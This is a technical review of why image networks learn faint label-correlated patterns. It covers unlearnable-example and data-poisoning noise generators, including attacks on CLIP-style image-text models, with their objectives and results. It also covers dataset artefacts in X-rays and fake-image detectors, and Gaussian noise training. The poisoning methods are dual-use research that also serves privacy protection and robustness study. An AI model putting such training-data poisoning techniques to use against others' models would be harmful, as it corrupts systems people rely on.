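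Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify using only the high-frequency part of the training images, which is fine detail that looks meaningless to people. They also argued that robustness should cover much more than small perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues agree.

Humans may be able to understand non-robust features to some extent, although Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, recounts an experiment in which people tried to pick the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most images, they chose correctly at a rate well above chance.

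### A generator that spoils the training set

The perturbations in the relabelled set work on ordinary photographs because similar patterns occur there. Noise that does not occur there can become a feature too. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a noise generator for this purpose. Their generator $g_\phi$ takes an image and returns noise for it, with every value limited to $\epsilon$. Its objective is

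$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta^*(\phi),x,y)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+g_\phi(x),y)\big].$$

The classifier trains on noisy images, and the generator is trained to raise the finished classifier's loss on clean images. In Adversarial Noise Training, the generator instead raises the loss on the noisy images, so the classifier has to learn to classify them correctly despite the noise. In the first setup, the classifier can use the noise as a feature, and doing so helps the generator raise the loss on clean images.

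Finding $\theta^*$ exactly would mean fully training a classifier for every change to the generator. Feng and colleagues instead go through a classifier's training step by step. At each step they compute how the current noise would change the classifier's weights, then adjust the generator so that this update would do more harm on clean images. They repeat the training run 500 times, each with a new classifier.

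| Accuracy of the classifier (%) | MNIST | ImageNet, two classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean test images | 99.3 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| Noisy training, clean test images | 0.25 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| Noisy training, noise alone as the input | 95.2 | 93.0 | 73.0 |

For the last row, Feng and colleagues ran the generator on the test images and gave the classifier only the resulting noise. It still predicted the images' true labels, which directly demonstrates that the network had learned noise as a feature. Since the generator receives no labels at this stage, it must extract the class from the image and encode it in the noise.

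The MNIST accuracy of 0.25% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the classifier could still tell digits apart but attached the wrong labels to them. Similarly, a linear classifier trained on the same noisy digits learned weights pointing in the opposite direction to those learned from clean digits. In a variant where the generator targeted a particular mistake, the classifier labeled 79.7% of clean test digits as the next digit.

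The MNIST noise was fairly strong, with a limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and accuracy dropped sharply only above 0.15. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.032, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The two-class ImageNet test had only 100 images, and accuracy after noisy training varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 points.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Their aim was to let people publish photographs that are useless for training, and they called the result unlearnable examples. An adversarial perturbation raises the loss on an image. Their error-minimising noise lowers it:

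$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_i L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

The method alternates between training the network briefly and adjusting the noise by projected gradient descent to lower the loss. In the formula for the two-patch network, each example's contribution to a weight update is multiplied by $c_i$, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. The same factor appears in any two-class network trained with a cross-entropy loss. Once the noise alone makes the prediction correct, $c_i$ is close to zero and the photograph contributes almost nothing to the weights.

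The noise is either a separate pattern for each image or one pattern shared by all images of a class. A ResNet-18 produced the following results on clean test images.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean training | One pattern per image | Clean training | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 8.2 | 96.0 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 19.9 | 95.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 14.8 | 70.5 | 4.0 |
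| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 2.7 |

The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, or 16 for ImageNet. The first ImageNet column has a lower baseline accuracy because it used a fifth of the data. The networks trained on one noise pattern per image still learned something about the pictures, since they scored above the 1% that guessing gives with 100 classes.

Huang and colleagues compared error-minimising noise with random and adversarial noise on CIFAR-10. Random or adversarial noise generated separately for each image had little effect on training. But when they drew random noise once per class and added the same pattern to every image of that class, accuracy on clean images collapsed later in training. The network learned these random patterns as features because they recurred with the label, even though they were unrelated to the objects in the images.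 It learned from the pictures first, so stopping at about the 15th pass through the data avoided most of the harm. With error-minimising noise, accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training.

The harm also depends on the class having no clean training images. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried a noise pattern for their class, accuracy was 87.2%, slightly above the 84.3% from training on the clean 20% alone. When only the bird images carried noise, the network misclassified nearly all clean birds and did about as well as before on the other classes. In a face recognition test, 50 people out of 10,575 had noise on their training photographs. The network recognised clean photographs of these people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

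A network trained with some clean data can classify clean images well, as the 87.2% shows, and still learn the planted pattern as a feature. In another experiment, they added the pattern of a different class to clean test images and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. Adversarial patterns, one per class, switched more than 75% of predictions when only 20% of the training images had carried them. Error-minimising and random patterns had to be in at least 80% of the training images to reach a similar rate.

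### Why the noise is easy to learn

Huang and colleagues explained the two forms of noise differently. A shared pattern plainly correlates with the label, but they saw no explicit correlation when each image has its own noise. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial noise vectors computed separately for each image resemble each other within a class, which gives a reason to think that per-image noise also correlates with the label.

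A set of noise vectors $r_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$ is linearly separable if some fixed vector $v$ has a positive inner product with every $y_ir_i$. A classifier that only takes a weighted sum of the inputs can then sort all of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, $f(x)=a^\top\max(0,Wx)$. One gradient step that raises the loss on image $x$ gives noise in the direction

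$$r=-c\,y\,W^\top D_x\,a,$$

where $c$ is again the probability assigned to the wrong label, and $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the hidden units active for this image and sets the others to zero. About half the units are active for any given image. Every noise vector therefore contains roughly half of the same vector $W^\top a$, with a sign that depends only on the label. The remainder differs from image to image, but it is nearly perpendicular to $W^\top a$.

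Choosing $v=-W^\top a$ turns the inner product into $c\,a^\top WW^\top D_xa$. If each unit were active or inactive at random, the part after $c$ would have mean 1/2 and variance

$$\frac{5}{4m}+\frac1d+\frac{2}{md}$$

for $m$ hidden units and $d$ input numbers. With 3,072 inputs and 4,000 units, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so the mean is twenty standard deviations above zero. The full proof deals with the fact that which units are active depends on the weights and the image. It also covers very wide networks after training, provided that their weights have stayed close to their starting values.

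One step of error-minimising noise is the same vector with the opposite sign, so it is also separable, with $-v$ in place of $v$. The proof does not extend to the procedure that Huang and colleagues used, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and repeats the step against a network that is already learning. Keeping only the sign invalidates the argument.

Experiments suggest that the linear separability of adversarial noise holds more widely, though in a weaker form. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.001 and computed adversarial noise against it at intervals during training. At every stage, a linear classifier could sort the noise vectors by class almost perfectly. It also did well on noise made from test images, though it could not fit the original images. With a step size of 0.1, the noise became less separable as training went on. One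 reason they give is that the label dominates the gradient less once the network predicts it well. But the linear classifier still did better on the noise than on the images, and a two-layer network could still fit the noise perfectly.

Linear separability helps to explain why a network might learn planted noise before it learns shapes. If all the noise in a class shares a direction, every image in that class pushes the weights the same way, as the signal patch does in the two-patch model. Recognising a frog in any position takes several layers that have to develop together. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure which the network learns first, and linear separability alone does not determine the order. Huang and colleagues gave each class its own random pattern, and their networks learned useful things about the images before coming to rely on the patterns, even though the patterns were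 perfectly separable. Error-minimising noise probably has a stronger effect because it follows the directions to which a network responds most, while a random pattern of the same size is mostly perpendicular to them.

### Images with captions

Image-text models usually train without class labels. CLIP, the best-known design, has one encoder for images and one for text. Contrastive training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planted noise still works in this setting.

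Captioned images have no classes, so a fixed pattern per class is impossible. Noise can still be optimised for each image, with that image's caption as the target. In classification, thousands of frog pictures share one target, so their noise converges on a common direction. Captions differ between pictures and their embeddings are scattered, so the noise has to encode many different associations, each with few examples.

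Liu and colleagues measured the effect by retrieval: given a test image, how often does a correct caption appear among the first ten results?

| Found in the first ten (%) | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 22.7 | 46.5 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial noise on images | 12.9 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| Error-minimising noise on images | 13.8 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus three added words | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
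| Random ranking | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Error-minimising noise removed less than half of the performance on the smallest dataset but nearly all of it on MS-COCO, the largest, so varied captions do not always protect a model. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of captions, which brings the embeddings closer together and gives the noise more of a common target. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in the number of training steps, and adversarial noise shows the opposite trend, with almost no effect on MS-COCO.

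For the row with added words, Liu and colleagues changed the captions as well as the images. They put three extra words in front of each caption and optimised these words together with the image noise. While computing the noise, they shuffled the original captions among the images but kept each image's added words with it, so that the noise would be associated with those words and not with the rest of the caption. The network can then lower its loss by linking the noise in an image to the added words, and on the two Flickr datasets retrieval fell to a few per cent. After the first pass through the data, the training loss was already lower than with any other noise they tried, which fits the idea that the network learns such a link early.

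Prior training can also make a difference. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models to match photographs of celebrities with invented names. With clean photographs, a version with a ResNet-50 image encoder ranked the right match in its top ten for 80.7% of the test photographs. Planted noise and three added words reduced this to 6.7%. A version with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 94.0% with clean data and 93.3% with the noise and added words. Liu and colleagues had computed the noise on a ResNet-50, and they suggest that the vision transformer's different architecture and starting weights explain why the noise had little effect on it.

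### Tests of remedies

Huang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and tried several methods that might keep the noise from dominating what the networks learned. Four were augmentations. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Fast AutoAugment changes contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation. Training already included the standard crops, flips and rotations.

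| Accuracy on clean test images (%) | One pattern per image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Cutout | 19.3 | 14.6 |
| CutMix | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| Mixup | 58.5 | 17.6 |

None of the four augmentations comes near the 95% of clean training, and a pattern shared by the thousands of images in a class survives all of them almost intact. Augmentation therefore does not protect the encoder from noise that recurs with the label, although it did protect the encoder from random labels in the experiments of Anagnostidis and colleagues.

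Ilyas and colleagues expected random noise added during training to disturb non-robust features more than robust ones, making a network less likely to use the non-robust ones. However, when Huang and colleagues added random noise, with the same limit of 8, on top of the class patterns, it did not improve accuracy on clean images, which was 14.9% with the random noise and 16.4% without it. They were testing mixed noise from different sources, not a defence, so the result doesn't show what noise redrawn at every training step would do.

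Redrawing the random noise would probably not help much at this size, for the same reason that independent noise leaves the checkerboard detectable. Multiplying each of the 3,072 numbers in a full-allowance class pattern by its sign and averaging the results gives 8. Adding random noise typically shifts that average by only about 0.08.

Adversarial training did far better, reaching about 85% accuracy on clean test images for either form of planted noise, with perturbations of up to 8 to each number in an image. Ordinary training on clean data scored 10 points higher, but not all of that gap is due to the noise, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy when the training data is clean. When Huang and colleagues raised the planted noise to 24 and kept the training perturbations at 8, accuracy was still 79%.

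That last figure is surprising if adversarial training works only by reversing patterns. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 8 cannot reverse a pattern of size 24, so the network could have kept relying on it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) offers another explanation. Error-minimising noise makes the ordinary loss small, but adversarial perturbations of the same images can raise it considerably, so the network keeps learning from those images.

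Huang and colleagues scored all these remedies by accuracy on clean images. The scores show that adversarial training lets a network learn the pictures, but not whether the network also learns the planted patterns, since a network with 87.2% accuracy had learned both. Testing whether adversarial training removes the patterns as features would require giving the trained network the noise alone, as Feng and colleagues did, or adding the pattern of one class to images of another.

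Adversarial training may also plant noise, because it computes each perturbation from the correct label. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made against an adversarially trained network are even easier to sort by class than those made against an ordinary one. They conjecture that a network may fit these perturbations instead of the true features, which would partly explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images.

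The protection also depends on how the planted noise was made. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* describes a generator for noise that minimises the adversarial training loss. It adds a third level to the optimisation, in which an inner attacker perturbs each noisy image to raise the loss. The generator and the classifier then both lower the loss that remains. This noise is meant to keep the loss low even under attack, which removes the advantage adversarial training had over the original error-minimising noise.

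## Camera, compression and collection traces in ordinary datasets

Ordinary datasets can contain noise that correlates with the label even though nobody planted it, because images of different classes often come from different sources. Scanners differ in contrast, cameras in sensor noise and websites in compression settings. If most images of one class come from one source, the traces of that source predict the label.

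*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published COVID-19 classifiers used X-rays from a public collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou as their examples without the disease. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from other hospitals and mostly from adults. A network could therefore separate the two groups by body size or scanner without detecting any sign of the disease.

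Finding a trace in the images or in a network's embeddings shows only that the information is available. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the trace, or its link to the label, while keeping everything else the same.

### Patterns in ImageNet

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet for patterns strongly correlated with particular labels. Such a search always finds some coincidences. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the average strength of an irrelevant pattern in one class typically differs from its average over the whole dataset by about 0.03 standard deviations. Among 10,000 irrelevant patterns, the largest difference would be about 0.11. Mandal and colleagues therefore applied statistical controls to remove chance correlations, then tested whether the remaining patterns changed trained networks'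 predictions.

The patterns changed predictions predictably, and their effects were more targeted than those of generic corruptions. Fog or blur can push an image towards many wrong classes, whereas a pattern linked to one label should push it towards that label. Mandal and colleagues compare the patterns to backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data to switch predictions later. The class patterns of Huang and colleagues worked this way, but in this case the dataset already linked the patterns to labels.

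The patterns also worked on networks with different architectures. Universal perturbations can do this too, but they are optimised against a particular network. Mandal and colleagues derived their patterns from the dataset's statistics, without optimising against any network, so the patterns cannot have been fitted to one network's flaws. This supports their conclusion that some of the vulnerability comes from the data.

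Ruling out chance with statistical controls doesn't establish whether a pattern is meaningless. Blue water, for example, is common in photographs of ships, and people use it as a clue too. The experiment is good evidence that networks use label-linked patterns in an ordinary dataset, but it doesn't show how many of those patterns a person would call noise.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Indiana University's network. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling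 there was also more liberal, counting pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

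The problem also arises within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Ties count as one half, so guessing gives 0.5. Consider a rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. In the two collections together, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so the rule has an AUC of

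$$\frac{1+0.915-0.201}{2}\approx0.86.$$

On the test images, the measured value was 0.861.

A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. On each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, about the same as networks trained on that hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data therefore did little to improve pneumonia recognition within either hospital, and much of the higher combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training images.

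To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
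| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal at the training hospitals, the networks did about as well at Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the networks' score at the training hospitals rose above their score at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used traces of the hospital, because the datasets were built to differ only in how closely the hospital predicted the disease.

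The scores at Indiana also suggest, though much more weakly, that relying on which hospital an X-ray came from made networks worse at recognising pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the most unequal and the equal sets overlap. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher at Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), though these intervals overlap too. The clearer harm is that testing a network on its training hospitals overstates how well it works elsewhere.

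### File formats and generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images learn from datasets of photographs and generated pictures. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six such datasets. All six stored the generated pictures in the lossless PNG format, while all or most of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs. JPEG rounds off detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves faint marks at their edges. A detector can use these marks to do well on such a dataset without learning how generated pictures differ from photographs.

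In one study, researchers tested ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. They trained each detector on one generator and tested it on all eight. Accuracy was nearly perfect on pictures from the generator used in training. But when they mildly compressed the test images, at a JPEG quality of 95, average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.9%, where guessing gives about 50%. The detectors now classified many generated pictures as photographs.

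Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed photographs of faces and compressed them by increasing amounts. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of them as photographs without compression, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This improvement cannot come from compression destroying the traces that generators leave, because photographs contain none, so the detector must have been using JPEG marks as a feature of photographs.

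They then removed the difference from the training data by using only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressing the generated pictures to match.

| Quality of the compressed test images | Original training data (%) | Matched compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 55.1 |

Matching the compression helped, but at the lowest quality the detectors still did little better than guessing. Real traces of generation probably disappear under heavy compression too.

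Image size was another trace. The detectors shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and a photograph about 450 pixels wide shrinks more than a generated picture 256 pixels wide. The amount of shrinking affects fine detail, so it can reveal the original size. Grommelt and colleagues matched size as well as compression for three generators whose pictures are 512 by 512 pixels. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set was cut from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Swin-T, a transformer, improved from 74.1% to 85.8%.

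Accuracy fell in only one case, where detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, another of these three generators. Their earlier score had come partly from recognising an image size that the two generators share. Removing a trace can therefore lower accuracy on test images that contain it while raising accuracy on others.

Randomly compressing the training images is an easier remedy, but Grommelt and colleagues argue that some of the difference remains, because the photographs are then JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images only once. The second compression changes an image again.

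Later work on detectors tries to control for file format. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test set that stores both real and generated images in raw format, and a small version of GenImage in which both are similarly compressed.

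### Camera and processing traces in image encoders

Developers often use embeddings from general-purpose encoders such as CLIP without further training. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, some trained on ImageNet labels, some on captions (as CLIP was), and the rest on images alone with strong augmentation.

Researchers first tested whether image embeddings contain traces of how the images were processed. They processed ImageNet images with randomly chosen settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. For image-text encoders, accuracy could exceed 80% for JPEG compression (six settings), sharpening (three) and resizing (three). The JPEG qualities ranged only from 75 to 95, and people often can't see such differences.

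Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with data about the cameras used. A photograph's subject can indicate which camera took it, because people photograph birds and meals with different lenses. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph and used different photographers for training and testing. With only the border visible, a classifier could identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time using any of the image-text encoders, and more than 30% of the time using some of them. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

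To find out whether the traces affect predictions of content, they classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the nearest embeddings. They varied the processing in several ways:

- All training images had the same setting as the test image.
- All training images had a different setting from the test image.
- Only training images of the correct class had the test image's setting.
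- Only training images of the wrong classes had it.
- Each training image had a random setting.

Accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with one setting throughout when the test image had a different setting from all the training images, or when the settings were random. For some encoders, it changed much more when the setting depended on the class. Accuracy rises if the test image shares its setting with training images of the correct class, and falls if it shares it with those of the wrong classes. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and image-text encoders were the most sensitive. A benchmark like ImageNet-C changes only the test images, so it would miss most of this effect.

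The type of camera could also change which image an encoder ranked as most similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with another digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other photograph of the same scene in a collection. This was easier when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the matching photograph. When the rest came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, a nearly perfect encoder could fall below 85%, even though the scenes were the same in both tests.

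Some of these arrangements are extreme, and Ramos and colleagues describe them as corner cases. The arrangements show that a classifier using the embeddings can confuse processing with content, but not that the encoders learned the traces because the traces predicted something during training, since an encoder may just preserve many details of its input.

Ramos and colleagues suspected that weak augmentation was a cause, since the encoders trained on images alone were the least affected. They trained an image-text encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. With these augmentations, processing settings could be read from the embeddings much less accurately and had much less effect on predictions. Camera traces also became harder to read, but less consistently. Augmentation can't be the full explanation, because SigLIP, another image-text encoder, doesn't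 use heavy augmentation yet preserves less information about JPEG compression than some similar models.

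## Training with fixed random noise

The simplest way to make a network rely less on faint patterns is to add random noise to its training images. Each time an image is used, the computer draws new random numbers, adds them to the image and keeps the label. The numbers are usually Gaussian, with a standard deviation $s$ that the researcher chooses in advance.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

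The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts $w\cdot x$ and has the squared loss $(w\cdot x-y)^2$. Noise $\delta$ shifts the prediction by $w\cdot\delta$, so the loss on the noisy input is

$$(w\cdot x-y)^2+2(w\cdot x-y)(w\cdot\delta)+(w\cdot\delta)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different noise values also average to zero, because the values are independent, and the square of each value averages to $s^2$. This leaves

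$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+s^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean inputs with a penalty of $s^2$ times the squared length of the weights.

Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ and a feature always equals the label. A model needs a weight of 1 to predict the label from this feature, but a weight of 10 if the feature's values are only $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. With $s=0.1$, the penalties for these weights are 0.01 and 1.0. Always predicting zero also gives a loss of 1, so using the fainter feature with a weight of 10 is no improvement.

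The penalty can also make a model prefer a less reliable feature. If the faint feature is always right and the strong one is right 80% of the time, the best model without noise puts all its weight on the faint feature. With $s=0.1$, the best weights are about 0.36 for the strong feature and 3.9 for the faint one, so the two contribute about equally to the prediction. With $s=0.3$, the weights are about 0.51 and 0.69, and the strong feature contributes seven times as much as the faint one.

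In an image, the noise penalty depends on the L2 size of the whole pattern, not just on how faint it is at each pixel. To shift the output by 1, a model needs weights of length at least 1 divided by that size. The checkerboard on the cat pictures has an L2 size of about 6.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so noise with $s=0.1$ penalises its use by only about 0.0003. If the same checkerboard covered only a 20-by-20 patch, the penalty would be about 0.034, more than a hundred times as large. Random noise therefore mainly discourages the use of patterns that are faint and cover a small area.

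### Memorisation under fresh noise

The same penalty applies to memorised details. In a linear version of the two-patch model, fitting $N$ labels from the noise patches alone requires weights of squared length about $N/(\sigma^2d)$, because each example needs its own direction. Using the signal requires a squared length of $1/\|\mu\|_2^2$, however many examples there are. In the earlier example, where the noise vectors are ten times as long as the signal, the two penalties are equal at 100 examples. At 1,000 examples, the penalty for memorising is ten times the penalty for using the signal.

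Training with random noise only works if new noise is drawn at each step. A network trained on one fixed noisy copy of each image could memorise the copy, including its noise.

Fresh noise makes memorisation harder but does not prevent it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images under the same noise, so it had fitted details specific to the training images.

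Geometry helps explain how it could do so. Two images that differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 numbers are about 5.5 apart in L2 distance. The noise typically moves an image only 0.15 along the line between them, so a network can still tell them apart.

### Where the argument breaks down for deep networks

For a model $f$ that is not linear, a second-order approximation of the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+s^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+s^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\Delta f(x).$$

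Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of curvature. In a linear model the gradient is $w$ and the curvature is zero, which gives the earlier formula. In a network, the penalty applies to how fast the output changes with the image, regardless of the weights in any one layer. The review *Quantum machine learning* (2017) traces this link between noise and smoothness to work by Bishop in 1995.

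Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) point out in *Staying on the Manifold* that the curvature term vanishes only when the model fits the training labels. Until then, training with noise can also push the network's output to curve in whichever direction lowers the loss.

The averages also assume unlimited noise draws. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analysed a random feature model, in which only the last layer learns. It found that Gaussian noise is equivalent to a weighted penalty on the squared weights when the number of noise draws tends to infinity.

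More seriously, the approximation holds only for small noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 224-by-224 image has an L2 norm of about 194, roughly that of the average ImageNet image. Training also clips the noisy values to between 0 and 1, so the noise no longer has mean zero. It brightens black pixels by about 0.2 on average and darkens white ones by the same amount.

Networks can also avoid much of the penalty by using their nonlinearity. For the faint feature with values of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, a linear model at full weight has a penalty of 0.09. A network that outputs only the sign of the feature is wrong about once in 2,300 draws, so its expected loss is about 0.002. A deep network can therefore keep a faint feature as long as the noise rarely reverses its sign.

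Finally, noisy images are unlike real ones. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, and Jacobsen and colleagues note that Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to those directions. If photographs could vary in 1,000 of the 150,528 directions, less than 1% of the squared size of the noise would lie in them. Training on noisy images therefore may not help a network with the changes that real photographs undergo. Jacobsen and colleagues propose noise that follows the shape of the data instead. It improved generalisation on strongly curved surfaces, but their main tests used known surfaces in three dimensions, whose shape is much easier to describe than that of photographs.

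### Conflicting early results

Theory therefore leaves open whether noise training helps against other kinds of damage, and the early experiments gave conflicting results. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 classes. A network trained on one type of distortion outperformed human observers on that type. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

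Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on every distortion except one of these two noises, it reached 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing one, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. They concluded that training on distorted images may not be enough for general robustness.

However, their noise was very strong. The salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and the uniform noise was added to greyscale images at 30% contrast. A network trained on such images may learn methods specific to one kind of noise because little else in the image is usable.

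Ford and colleagues, who mainly studied the link between errors on noisy images and adversarial examples, found a moderate benefit from training with noise. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, adding noise to each image with a standard deviation drawn between 0 and 0.4. They tested it on the ImageNet-C corruptions they could run, except Gaussian noise.

| Accuracy of Inception v3 (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training |
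|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 corruptions | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Low contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

Much of the gain was on shot and impulse noise. On the other nine corruptions, average accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%, and accuracy in fog and at low contrast fell by about 6 points.

Even tolerance to Gaussian noise was fragile. Ford and colleagues applied these corruptions in the computer's memory, whereas the published ImageNet-C images are compressed as JPEGs. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% on the uncompressed images and 10% on the compressed ones, although people can hardly see the difference.

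*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) found even less benefit outside the noise corruptions. Noise training lowered a ResNet-50's mean Corruption Error from 75.3 to 73.9, or from 76.3 to 75.4 when the noise corruptions were excluded. Its clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.6%. Another network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 94.1%. We would expect this loss if noise training makes a network give up some faint features that are useful on clean images, but it doesn't identify those features.

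Their alternative, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a randomly placed square, so the network can still learn from fine detail in the rest of the image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 96.6%. Error on corruptions other than noise was 14% lower than with ordinary training, whereas noise over the whole image reduced it by less than 1%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowered the mean Corruption Error to 71.4. Clean accuracy was 76.0%, still slightly below ordinary training, so for this network the method reduced the accuracy lost to noise training but did not eliminate it.

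### Tuning the noise level

Rusak and colleagues got much better results in 2020 from nearly the same method. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tried nine standard deviations for the noise and found that about 0.5 worked best.

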